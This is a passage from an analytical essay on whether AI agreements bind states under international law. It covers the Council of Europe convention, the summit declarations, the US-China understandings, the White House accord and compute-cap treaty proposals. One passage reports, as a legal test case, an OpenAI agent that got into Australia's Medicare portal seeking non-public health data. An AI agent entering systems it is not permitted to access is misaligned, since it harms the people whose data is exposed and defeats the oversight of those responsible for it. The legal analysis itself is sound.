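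Under international law, the party to a treaty is the state, which remains the same through elections and even revolutions. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later, and the new government cancelled his contracts. Britain brought claims on behalf of a bank and an oil company. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco had been able to bind Costa Rica even though he had come to power unconstitutionally. Taft still rejected the bank's claim because the bank had known that Tinoco wanted the money for himself.

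Follesdal is similarly cautious about undemocratic governments. He thinks it may be right to deny them the power to leave their successors with loans to repay, but that there can be stronger reasons to let them make some treaties, for example because treaties make their conduct predictable to others. A treaty on frontier AI would be a good candidate, because if China's promises lapsed when its leadership changed, the United States would have little reason to make concessions in return.

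The complaint on behalf of later generations also applies to governments that refuse a treaty, since their successors have to live with that choice too. Refusal may even be harder to reverse. Later governments can usually withdraw from a treaty or renegotiate it, but they cannot recall a dangerous model once copies are on thousands of computers around the world.

### Consent under threat

For centuries lawyers regarded the treaties that victors dictated to the defeated as binding. The Vienna Convention limits this. Article 51 denies legal effect to consent obtained by coercing a state's representative through acts or threats against him. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, experienced both kinds of coercion in March 1939. German leaders pressed him through the night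 in Berlin, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, until Hácha signed his country over to Hitler.

The rule in Article 52 also binds states outside the Convention. In 1973 the ICJ said there was little doubt that an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void. Iceland had suggested that the presence of British warships had pushed it into a 1961 fishing agreement. The Court found no evidence for this and held that the two countries had negotiated freely.

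Suppose the United States tells a Gulf state that it will cut off exports of advanced chips unless the state joins a treaty on testing frontier models. The Gulf state thinks the treaty is bad, but its new data centres are useless without the chips, so it joins and is bound by the treaty. At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of developing countries proposed extending Article 52 to economic and political pressure. They withdrew the proposal after Western states opposed it, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure. The declaration does not make treaties void.

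A state can consent to a treaty, in this legal sense, without being enthusiastic about it. Pellet's *Consenting Is Not Willing* distinguishes consenting to a rule from wanting it, and Guzman treats offers of aid and threats of retaliation as a normal part of international relations. If this kind of pressure made treaties void, few would be valid. A state under pressure could not get anything in return for its promise, so the Gulf state would have neither the treaty nor the chips.

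Suppose instead that a nuclear power threatens to bomb the data centres unless the Gulf state joins the same treaty. The treaty is then void, even if its terms are sensible. If the Gulf state later comes to like those terms, it will have to agree to them again.

Whether the threat is lawful matters more to the difference between the two cases than how little choice the Gulf state has. The Gulf state has even less choice when bombers are on their way, but it also has even more reason to want its promise to count, since the promise might call them off. The United States is normally free to stop selling chips, while the nuclear power has no right to bomb anyone, and the law should not let a state profit from an unlawful threat. This fits Article 52, which covers only force that violates the Charter's principles. If the UN Security Council had authorised the force, a treaty signed under that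 threat would not be void on this ground.

The same reasoning helps explain an exception that puzzles Follesdal. Under Article 75, a peace treaty may bind a state that started a war of aggression, even if the state signed under duress, provided the duress came from measures that conform to the Charter. Such a treaty might limit the state's military AI. Follesdal argues that an aggressor has no legitimate interest in continuing its aggression, and that even an aggressor benefits from being able to make a credible promise to stop.

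But the explanation does not fit the law perfectly. Suppose cutting off the chips would break a trade treaty between the United States and the Gulf state. The threat would then be unlawful too, but the AI treaty would still be valid because trade sanctions are not force. The law is also stricter about pressure on individual negotiators than on states. If American officials threatened to freeze the chief negotiator's personal bank account, the Gulf state could probably invoke Article 51 to invalidate the AI treaty. The International Law Commission, which drafted that article, meant it to cover even a threat to ruin a negotiator's career by revealing a private indiscretion.

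In a real dispute, proving why a state signed would probably be the hard part. A Gulf state might face export controls while foreign warships exercised off its coast, and say years later that it had signed because of the warships. If the other party were the United States, the Gulf state could not use Article 66 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to bring the question before the ICJ. Unless the AI treaty itself named a court or an arbitrator, each side could keep insisting it was right.

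## Which AI agreements are treaties and which are political promises

Very few of the many AI agreements that governments have announced since 2023 are treaties. An agreement binds a state only if the state consents to a legal obligation, and governments often make agreements without intending to do so. A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty. In 1975 the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed a "declaration" on their maritime boundary, and in 2002 the ICJ held that it was a treaty and had bound both countries from the day they signed it.

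### What counts as an intention to be bound

Lawyers decide whether an agreement is a treaty by looking for an *intention to be bound*, meaning an intention to create legal rights and duties. Governments rarely state this intention explicitly, so courts have had to work out how to recognise it.

Courts do not require a written agreement to find a state bound. In July 1919 a Danish diplomat told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen and hoped Norway would not object to Danish sovereignty over the whole of Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen answered that Norway would make no difficulties. He made a note of the conversation, but nobody signed anything. Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931. In *Eastern Greenland* (1933), the ICJ's predecessor held that Ihlen's answer bound Norway because he had given it to another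 state's envoy, on behalf of his government, on a matter within his responsibilities as foreign minister. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but its Article 3 preserves whatever legal force an oral agreement has.

A state can even bind itself without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The next year the French president and several ministers announced that the 1974 round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the ICJ held that these announcements bound France because it had made them publicly and with an intention to be bound. It did not matter that no other state had accepted them or offered anything in return. The Court then dismissed both cases because the applicants had got what they wanted. Its finding of intention looks rather convenient, since France had refused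 to appear before the Court and had never called its announcements legally binding. However, the Court added that judges should read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

Most summit documents are harder to classify than Ihlen's answer because they mix promises with hopes. In 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued an unsigned joint communiqué, which said that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece later relied on that line to take the dispute to the Court. The Court said in *Aegean Sea* (1978) that a communiqué can be a treaty, depending on its actual terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew it up. Greece lost because the exchanges before and after the meeting showed that Turkey had been willing to consider going to the Court jointly, but had not agreed that Greece could go alone.

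In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha, which recorded that their governments could take a territorial dispute to the ICJ if Saudi mediation had not settled it by the following May. When Qatar did so, Bahrain relied on its minister's statement that he had never meant to conclude a legal agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him conclude one on territory by signature alone. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the Court held that the minister had signed a text recording commitments his government had accepted, and could not say afterwards that it was only a "political understanding". Judge Oda, the only dissenter, did not believe that either minister had thought he was signing a treaty.

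The majority's rule is better, though Oda may well have been right about what the ministers thought. Under that rule, judges in effect ask what the words and the setting would have led the other side to understand. If private intentions decided the matter, a government could take the benefit of another state's promise and later disown its own. The drawback is that a careless minister can bind a country by accident, and governments that know this tend to write more vaguely.

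Drafting conventions help predict whether an agreement is a treaty. "Shall" and "agree" suggest a treaty, while "should" and "intend" suggest a political commitment. Clauses on entry into force, disputes or withdrawal are also good evidence of a treaty, because they would be pointless in a document without legal effect. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires states to register their treaties with the UN, but they sometimes forget. In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the Court gave little weight to Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes.

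### From signature to a duty in force

A minister's signature on a treaty usually does not bind the state to its terms. If the treaty requires *ratification*, the government gets any approval its own law requires, then formally notifies the other states that it consents. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve what it calls treaties. Presidents conclude most American agreements with other states without such a vote, as *executive agreements*, but international law treats both kinds as treaties. A binding AI agreement is therefore more feasible for the United States than one might expect from the Senate's record on arms control, although the next president could also drop an executive agreement more easily than a Senate-approved treaty.

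A treaty binds the states that ratify it only once it enters into force, and most treaties with many parties require a minimum number of ratifications first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has more than 170 ratifications but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and some of these, including the United States and China, have not.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

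Suppose several states sign a treaty against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone run it. Before ratifying, one government publishes the weights of such a model, and people around the world download copies that it can never recover. Publishing them would probably breach Article 18. If the government had only trained a model larger than the treaty will allow, it could delete the model later, so the treaty could still achieve its purpose.

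A signatory can easily end this duty. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000, but in 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN that the country did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations from its signature. The letter is also evidence that the United States thought signing created obligations like those in Article 18, even though it is not a party to the Vienna Convention. Otherwise it would have had little reason to disclaim them.

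### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention is clearly a treaty, even without consulting case law, because it has clauses on ratification, entry into force, disputes and withdrawal, and its signatories plainly mean it to bind once it is in force.

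The Framework Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and takes effect about three months later, according to LexBlog. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union. Only the European Union had ratified it. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Union ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

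The Union's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the Union is not a member. None of its 27 member states has signed separately. Unless some of them do, those three ratifications have to come from the fifteen other Council of Europe members that have signed, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if all the missing ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before April 2027.

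China has not signed the text and had no part in drafting it. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia.

A few commentators treat the slow ratification as a sign that the signatories were never serious. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law". A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty without immediately changing its laws, because the text is loose. Ratification would be more demanding, because parliaments and ministries have to approve the convention, and once it enters into force, a Conference of the Parties will start to interpret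 it and review how states carry it out.

Jimoh's description fits the situation so far, but two years is not a long time for a treaty. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications. It opened for signature in November 2001, entered into force in July 2004, and later became one of the organisation's most successful treaties. Unless the AI convention falls well behind that pace, its delay won't prove much about anyone's motives.

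Its content is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to govern frontier AI with it. The convention requires each party to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to provide remedies for people it harms, and to assess and reduce the risks. The exclusions in Article 3 take out much of what matters at the frontier:

- *National security*: a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law.
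- *Defence*: national defence is outside the convention altogether.
- *Research and development*: work on systems that are not yet available for use is outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention covers public authorities in full, along with companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, a party must address the risks but may choose how. It can apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the convention's coverage of both public authorities and private actors to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention to have limited effect, partly because it exempts most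 private-sector activity. "Exempts" is slightly too strong, since parties must still address private-sector risks, but a party that chooses other measures keeps a great deal of freedom.

Parties have used this choice differently in their declarations so far. Norway will apply the main chapters to private companies. Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures but has not named any. The European Union will apply the chapters through its AI Act, which it had already passed in 2024. It limited its declaration to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems inside the Union.

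Suppose the United States ratified the convention and chose other appropriate measures. The research exclusion would apply while OpenAI trained a new model. If the Pentagon used the model to plan operations, the defence exclusion would apply. If a federal agency used it to decide who gets disability benefits, the convention would cover that use in full, and applicants would be entitled to remedies. If OpenAI released it to the public, the United States would have to address the risks to human rights, but a modest transparency law might be enough.

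The case of the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal is less clear. The research exclusion does not cover testing that could interfere with the right to privacy, and an agent that tries to obtain non-public health data could well do that, even though OpenAI's running it internally might look like research. The United States would then have had some duty to address the risk, but in 2026 it had only signed the convention, which was not yet in force. Leaving companies' internal agents unregulated for a few years would hardly defeat the convention's object and purpose, because Congress could still regulate them later. President Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI might even amount to a clear statement that the United States will not join, although the country was still on the list of signatories in October.

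In July 2026, China Daily reported an agreement on a global AI organisation. This agreement may be a second treaty, since states normally create international organisations by treaty. But founding an organisation does not by itself limit what anyone may build.

### The summit declarations

Governments have adopted a declaration at each of the main AI summits, in Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). None is a treaty, and few international lawyers would dispute that. In the Bletchley declaration, the governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent. They agreed to build their own policies on frontier risks, while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The text has no clause on ratification or entry into force, and the British government published it as a policy paper. The United States and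 China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, in which the governments presented their joint initiatives as voluntary.

Although 28 governments made these statements in public, at ministerial level or above, the statements are harder to treat as binding than France's in *Nuclear Tests*. France had announced that it would stop a specific activity by a date that anyone could check. If the British government had closed its AI testing institute the week after Bletchley, no other state could have identified a promise that Britain had broken.

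The declarations still matter to governments. The United States and Britain would not have refused to sign in Paris if they had thought the text meant nothing. Governments have reason to be cautious about signing because a court can use a political commitment as evidence of what reasonable care requires under some other duty, and because signing creates expectations at home and abroad. So a refusal to sign does not show that a government believes a text is binding.

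### The incident channel and dialogue of September 2026

The agreements between the United States and China matter more for frontier AI than the summit declarations do. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. They went further when Xi visited Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two countries "established" a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents.

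The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms but kept the word "AI". Two matching accounts are good evidence that the governments agreed on something. But neither is a joint text, and each government chose its own words, which states seldom do when they want a legal obligation. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

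The United States and the Soviet Union treated an older hotline agreement as binding, although it was titled only a memorandum of understanding. They signed it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, to set up a direct communications link. They agreed on a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup. Each government took responsibility for the equipment on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader.

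The public terms of the September channel include none of this detail. Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the real questions were whether the text covers a stolen model, a hack or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. If a Chinese agent broke into an American power company next month, Beijing could use the channel to explain itself, but no public term of the agreement obliges it to. Even if the agreement were binding, it would probably require the two states only to set up the channel and keep it open.

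A channel can be valuable even if neither government has a duty to use it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, worries that if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Both would want to give that assurance whether or not the law required it. They would have less reason to call about an incident that was embarrassing and not yet public, so a legal duty to notify might make a difference in those cases.

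### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work.

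There is a respectable argument that it binds both countries anyway:

1. An agreement between states can bind them without being in writing, as Article 3 of the Vienna Convention recognises.
2. A head of state can commit the state without showing any special authority, and Trump and Xi are both heads of state.
3. On Bessent's account, each accepted a limit on his own armed forces in return for the same limit on the other's.
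4. So each country now owes the other a legal duty to keep a human involved.

The parallel with *Eastern Greenland* is closer than it may seem, because Trump and Xi have more authority than Ihlen had and their exchange was as reciprocal as the one about Spitsbergen and Greenland. Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements and said competition over AI would not affect it. Xi's public remarks are at least consistent with Bessent's account. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to ensure AI always remains under human control.

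The argument's weakest step is the last, because two leaders can accept a limit without accepting it as a legal duty. Much depends on what they said, which nobody outside the meeting knows. Ihlen had written down his own answer, so the court could read it, whereas Bessent was summarising a conversation on television. He gave two versions of the limit, which both use "should" but differ in substance. The first covers any military decision and the second only major operations, so a ship's defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second.

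In his statement, Xi proposed further work and did not mention armed forces. Trump also referred to future action, saying that he and Xi were "going to do" their joint guardrails, according to the American broadcaster NPR. This sounds like the Greek and Turkish communiqué, in which the two prime ministers agreed on a direction but left the commitment for later.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for cooperation on safety* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi. This is less telling, because a government can oppose a worldwide regime and still make a bargain with one rival without contradicting itself.

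Bessent's statement would not bind the United States by itself either. In 2006 the ICJ accepted that ministers other than the foreign minister can sometimes bind a state on matters within their field. Bessent had taken part in the AI talks with China, but military command is outside a treasury secretary's field, and he was describing a promise, not making one. The Court has also been reluctant to find binding promises in interviews. In 1975 the president of Mali told a news agency that his country would accept a mediation commission's line for its border with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, even if the line ran through Mali's capital. A chamber of the Court declined in 1986 to treat this as a legal commitment, partly because nothing had prevented the two countries from concluding an ordinary agreement. Nothing prevented Trump and Xi from doing so either, since they talked for an afternoon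 and their staffs could have added a sentence to the written statements.

Secrecy is an unlikely reason for leaving the Shenzhen understanding unwritten, since Bessent announced it on television within a day. Governments do sometimes leave a serious promise unwritten because it is sensitive, and someone who thinks the understanding is binding can cite the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret, and they were gone by April 1963. This shows that a state may keep an oral promise, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether such a promise is legally binding. When the ambassador brought a letter from Khrushchev that recorded the arrangement, Kennedy handed it back because he did not want such a document to exist.

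Even leaders' signatures would not necessarily have created a legal duty. In 1975 the presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed a joint declaration about Bolivia's lost access to the sea. In 2018 the ICJ held that the declaration was essentially a political document, given its language about the "atmosphere of fraternity and cordiality" at their meeting. The case for a legal duty is weaker when states express goodwill without a written text.

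The Shenzhen understanding is probably a political commitment. A government lawyer using the British guidance would likely put the chance of a court finding it binding in the lowest band, under 30 per cent. That could change quickly. American law has long required the government to put any oral international agreement in writing and send it to Congress. If the State Department did so with this one, Washington would find it hard to deny that it had meant to be bound. A joint statement with the word "shall" would have much the same effect on both countries, and its drafters would have to choose between "any" decision and "major" operations.

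If either army hands a major operation over to a machine in the meantime, the other government can accuse its rival of breaking a promise, but not of breaking a treaty. On Follesdal's principle, that government might even be morally wronged if it had held back its own systems because it relied on the promise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It may have more practical effect on frontier development than the other agreements of 2026, because its signatories include most of the leading American developers.

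An AI agreement between a state and a company cannot be a treaty, even if both intend to be bound, because only one of them is a state. Britain argued otherwise about an oil concession that Iran granted to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1933, after the League of Nations had mediated between the British and Iranian governments. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, Britain told the ICJ that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain. The Court rejected this in 1952 because Britain was not a party to the contract, and taking part in the negotiations did not make it one.

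China and Australia have even less of a claim under the White House accord, since they took no part in it. If OpenAI dismissed its auditor, it would break a promise to the American government but owe other states nothing. The accord is also not a promise by the United States to the world, as the French announcements about nuclear tests were, because Trump was asking companies to act, not telling other governments what the United States would do.

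The accord could still become useful to other states. In a dispute over due diligence, Australia might cite it as evidence that Washington knew of the risks and thought outside audits a reasonable precaution. The United States could also make the audits a treaty obligation. If Trump and Xi promised each other in writing that every frontier developer in their countries would undergo such audits, the United States would owe China those audits even if the companies withdrew from the accord.

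## How exact and how lasting an AI treaty obligation can be

If Trump and Xi wrote outside audits into a treaty, the United States and China would owe each other only what its text required. A promise of "appropriate" audits would require very little, while a promise that an approved firm will examine every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps) would require much more. Either promise would bind from the day the treaty entered into force, but it might end within months if one government decided to leave.

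### How a court reads vague and exact clauses

Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. It must also consider any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other international law that applies between them. If the meaning is still unclear, Article 32 lets the court consult the negotiating record. These rules are also customary international law, so they apply to the United States even though it is not a party to the Convention.

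An AI treaty might say that each party "shall ensure safe innovation" in frontier AI. In 2011, a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal advised that a state sponsoring a private company to mine the deep seabed has a responsibility "to ensure" the company's compliance, and it read this as a duty of due diligence, which is weaker than a guarantee. The clause also gives no measure of safety, and the aim of innovation competes with it. A judge would look to the preamble for the treaty's purpose, but governments that wanted both aims in the clause would probably have put both in the preamble too.

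Some treaty clauses are too vague to create a duty of their own. A 1955 treaty between Iran and the United States begins by declaring that there shall be "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship" between them. Iran relied on this clause when it sued the United States for destroying its oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. In 1996 the ICJ held that the clause only stated an aim, which could help in interpreting the treaty's other articles.

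A state can still lose a case over a vague phrase. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan used this exception to kill about 3,600 minke whales in the Antarctic from 2005. In 2014 the ICJ held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits did not fall within the exception. It found, without trying to define science, that the programme's design was not reasonable for achieving Japan's own stated research aims.

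A court could treat "safe innovation" the same way. A government would probably lose if it had told the other parties that its testing institute was how it kept AI safe, then closed the institute without replacing it. Passing a weak law and enforcing it would probably be enough to win.

If a clause forbids any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ breaks it, whatever the preamble contains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that treaties often use numbers to avoid disputes about wording. A 1974 treaty, for example, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

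The cap is only as exact as the definition of what counts towards it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a disagreement over whether to count only initial training, or also later training and the computing used to run the finished model. Scher and colleagues include later training but not the computing used to run the model. They also count operations so that a developer cannot lower the total by switching to a less precise number format.

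Their draft shows how an exact clause can make a vague one verifiable. It bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an inspector only has to measure the training run.

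New technology can create disputes over what even a carefully worded treaty means. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to develop, test or deploy space-based missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such defences if they were based on new physical principles, such as lasers. Senators protested that they had approved the treaty on the opposite understanding, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the earlier interpretation.

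Courts can interpret general words in a treaty to include new developments. In 2009 the ICJ interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica free navigation on a Nicaraguan river for purposes of *comercio*. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 this meant trade in goods. The Court held that states that use a general term in a treaty without an end date normally expect its meaning to develop, and that the word now covered carrying tourists. "Training" in an AI treaty could similarly come to cover methods not yet invented, but no court could lower a numerical threshold such as 10²⁵ because technology had changed.

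### What the main proposals would oblige states to do

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is the most exact proposal. Each party would have to:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³;
- report any run above 10²² in advance, with its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site;
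- find and register, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025;
- ban research that would make frontier training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify.

The first limit is lower than it may look, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. By contrast, the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ only triggers extra duties for the developer, such as evaluation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* finds that proposed treaties generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation. The research ban would be the hardest part to apply, because researchers can come up with a good idea for training models without a data centre. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, embedded auditors and whistleblowers to detect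 such work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

An earlier draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, has since called for banning superintelligence outright. In a June 2026 article in Persuasion, he proposed that parties prevent anyone from developing it on their territory and use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders who try. He repeated the call in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

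A bare ban on superintelligence would make clear what is forbidden, but not when a state had broken it. Nobody can tell before a training run whether it will produce superintelligence, and a finding afterwards might come too late. Miotti argues that governments could monitor compliance because advanced AI depends on a few chip makers and on data centres visible from space. This suggests that a ban is workable, but also that negotiators would end up writing limits on chips or training runs.

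Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a slower route called a *framework convention*. States first accept general duties and set up a body that meets regularly, then add detailed rules in separate treaties called protocols. The general duties bind as soon as the convention is in force. They think this could bring American and Chinese allies into one system, whereas an exact treaty would probably attract only one camp. A framework convention would also leave the details until governments know more about the technology.

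Adding detailed obligations to a framework convention can take many years. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, its Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The ozone treaties are an encouraging exception. States concluded the Montreal Protocol within three years of the framework convention, and it entered into force only months after the convention did. Villalobos and Maas also warn that some governments treat a vague minimum as all they need to do.

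One proposal is a hybrid treaty that, unlike the Council of Europe's convention, would be open to all states. It would set exact duties wherever governments already agree, perhaps including a ban on some highly advanced systems that might escape control, and list the protocols that parties had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. The deadlines would be of limited help, because the ICJ's predecessor advised in 1931 that a duty to negotiate does not include a duty to reach agreement. The parties could therefore miss every deadline without breaking the treaty, provided they had negotiated in good faith.

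### Making states answer for companies

Any of these treaties has to cover companies that are not parties to it, so the verb that defines a state's duty to control them matters a great deal. "Ensure" probably requires only due diligence, as it does in seabed mining, and the ICJ's 2007 genocide judgment suggests that "prevent" is no stricter.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a phrase whose meaning is less settled. Each party promises "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits. If OpenAI hid a banned run from American regulators, the United States could argue that it had not permitted something it did not know about. China could answer that the treaty's purpose is to stop such runs altogether, and that elsewhere the draft requires each party to prohibit and prevent them. Both readings are reasonable, so the drafters should clarify which one they intend.

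The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 offers a stronger model. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted its companies to be able to operate there. Article VI was the compromise. It allows private companies to operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" there, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. The state must also authorise its companies' activities and supervise them continuously.

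Many space lawyers read this as making the state responsible for a company's conduct as if it were the state's own, even without proof that the government was careless. Others think Article VI mainly requires states to authorise and supervise companies' activities. The first reading fits the text better, because the article mentions responsibility for the activities separately from the duty to supervise them.

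Companies sometimes evade state supervision. In January 2018 the American company Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it feared they were too small to track. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the matter. If one of its satellites had hit a foreign spacecraft, the United States could not have excused itself simply by saying that the company had disobeyed.

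A similar article in an AI treaty would have changed the dispute over Australia's Medicare portal. If the treaty had also barred AI agents from entering foreign government systems without permission, OpenAI's conduct would have been enough to establish a US breach. Australia would not have needed to show that the US government knew about OpenAI's agent or should have foreseen what it would do. Governments may be reluctant to accept so much responsibility for companies they do not run, but they accepted it for space, where activities were dangerous and few companies could carry them out. Both conditions largely hold for frontier AI.

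The drafters would have to define "national activities" more carefully than the Outer Space Treaty does. A company registered in California might train a model in a Gulf data centre with engineers working from London. For research, the draft by Scher and colleagues tries to close this gap by making each state responsible for the part that happens within its jurisdiction. It might be safer to make the company's home state responsible for the whole training run as well, so that no part depends on a government that isn't a party to the treaty.

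### A fixed cap loosens every year

Even if every state and company obeys a cap, its effect changes over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less computing. If the amount of computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run at a cap of *C* operations does the work, after *t* years, that would take

*C* × *g*ᵗ

operations today. With a cap of 10²⁵, a threefold gain each year and three years, this is 10²⁵ × 27, or 2.7 × 10²⁶. The treaty would still contain the same number, but it would allow models that take 27 times as much computing to train today.

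Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. The 95 per cent range was five to fourteen months, which implies a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold.

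| Yearly gain | Basis | A run at 10²⁵ after three years equals, today | Cap needed after three years to hold the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | low end of the 2024 study | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | figure used by Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 5.3 | high end of the 2024 study | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.7 × 10²² |

These estimates are rough and no longer new. They measure general performance in language models, which may not track the ability to design a pathogen or break into a network. They would also be too low if AI systems themselves speed up the research. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

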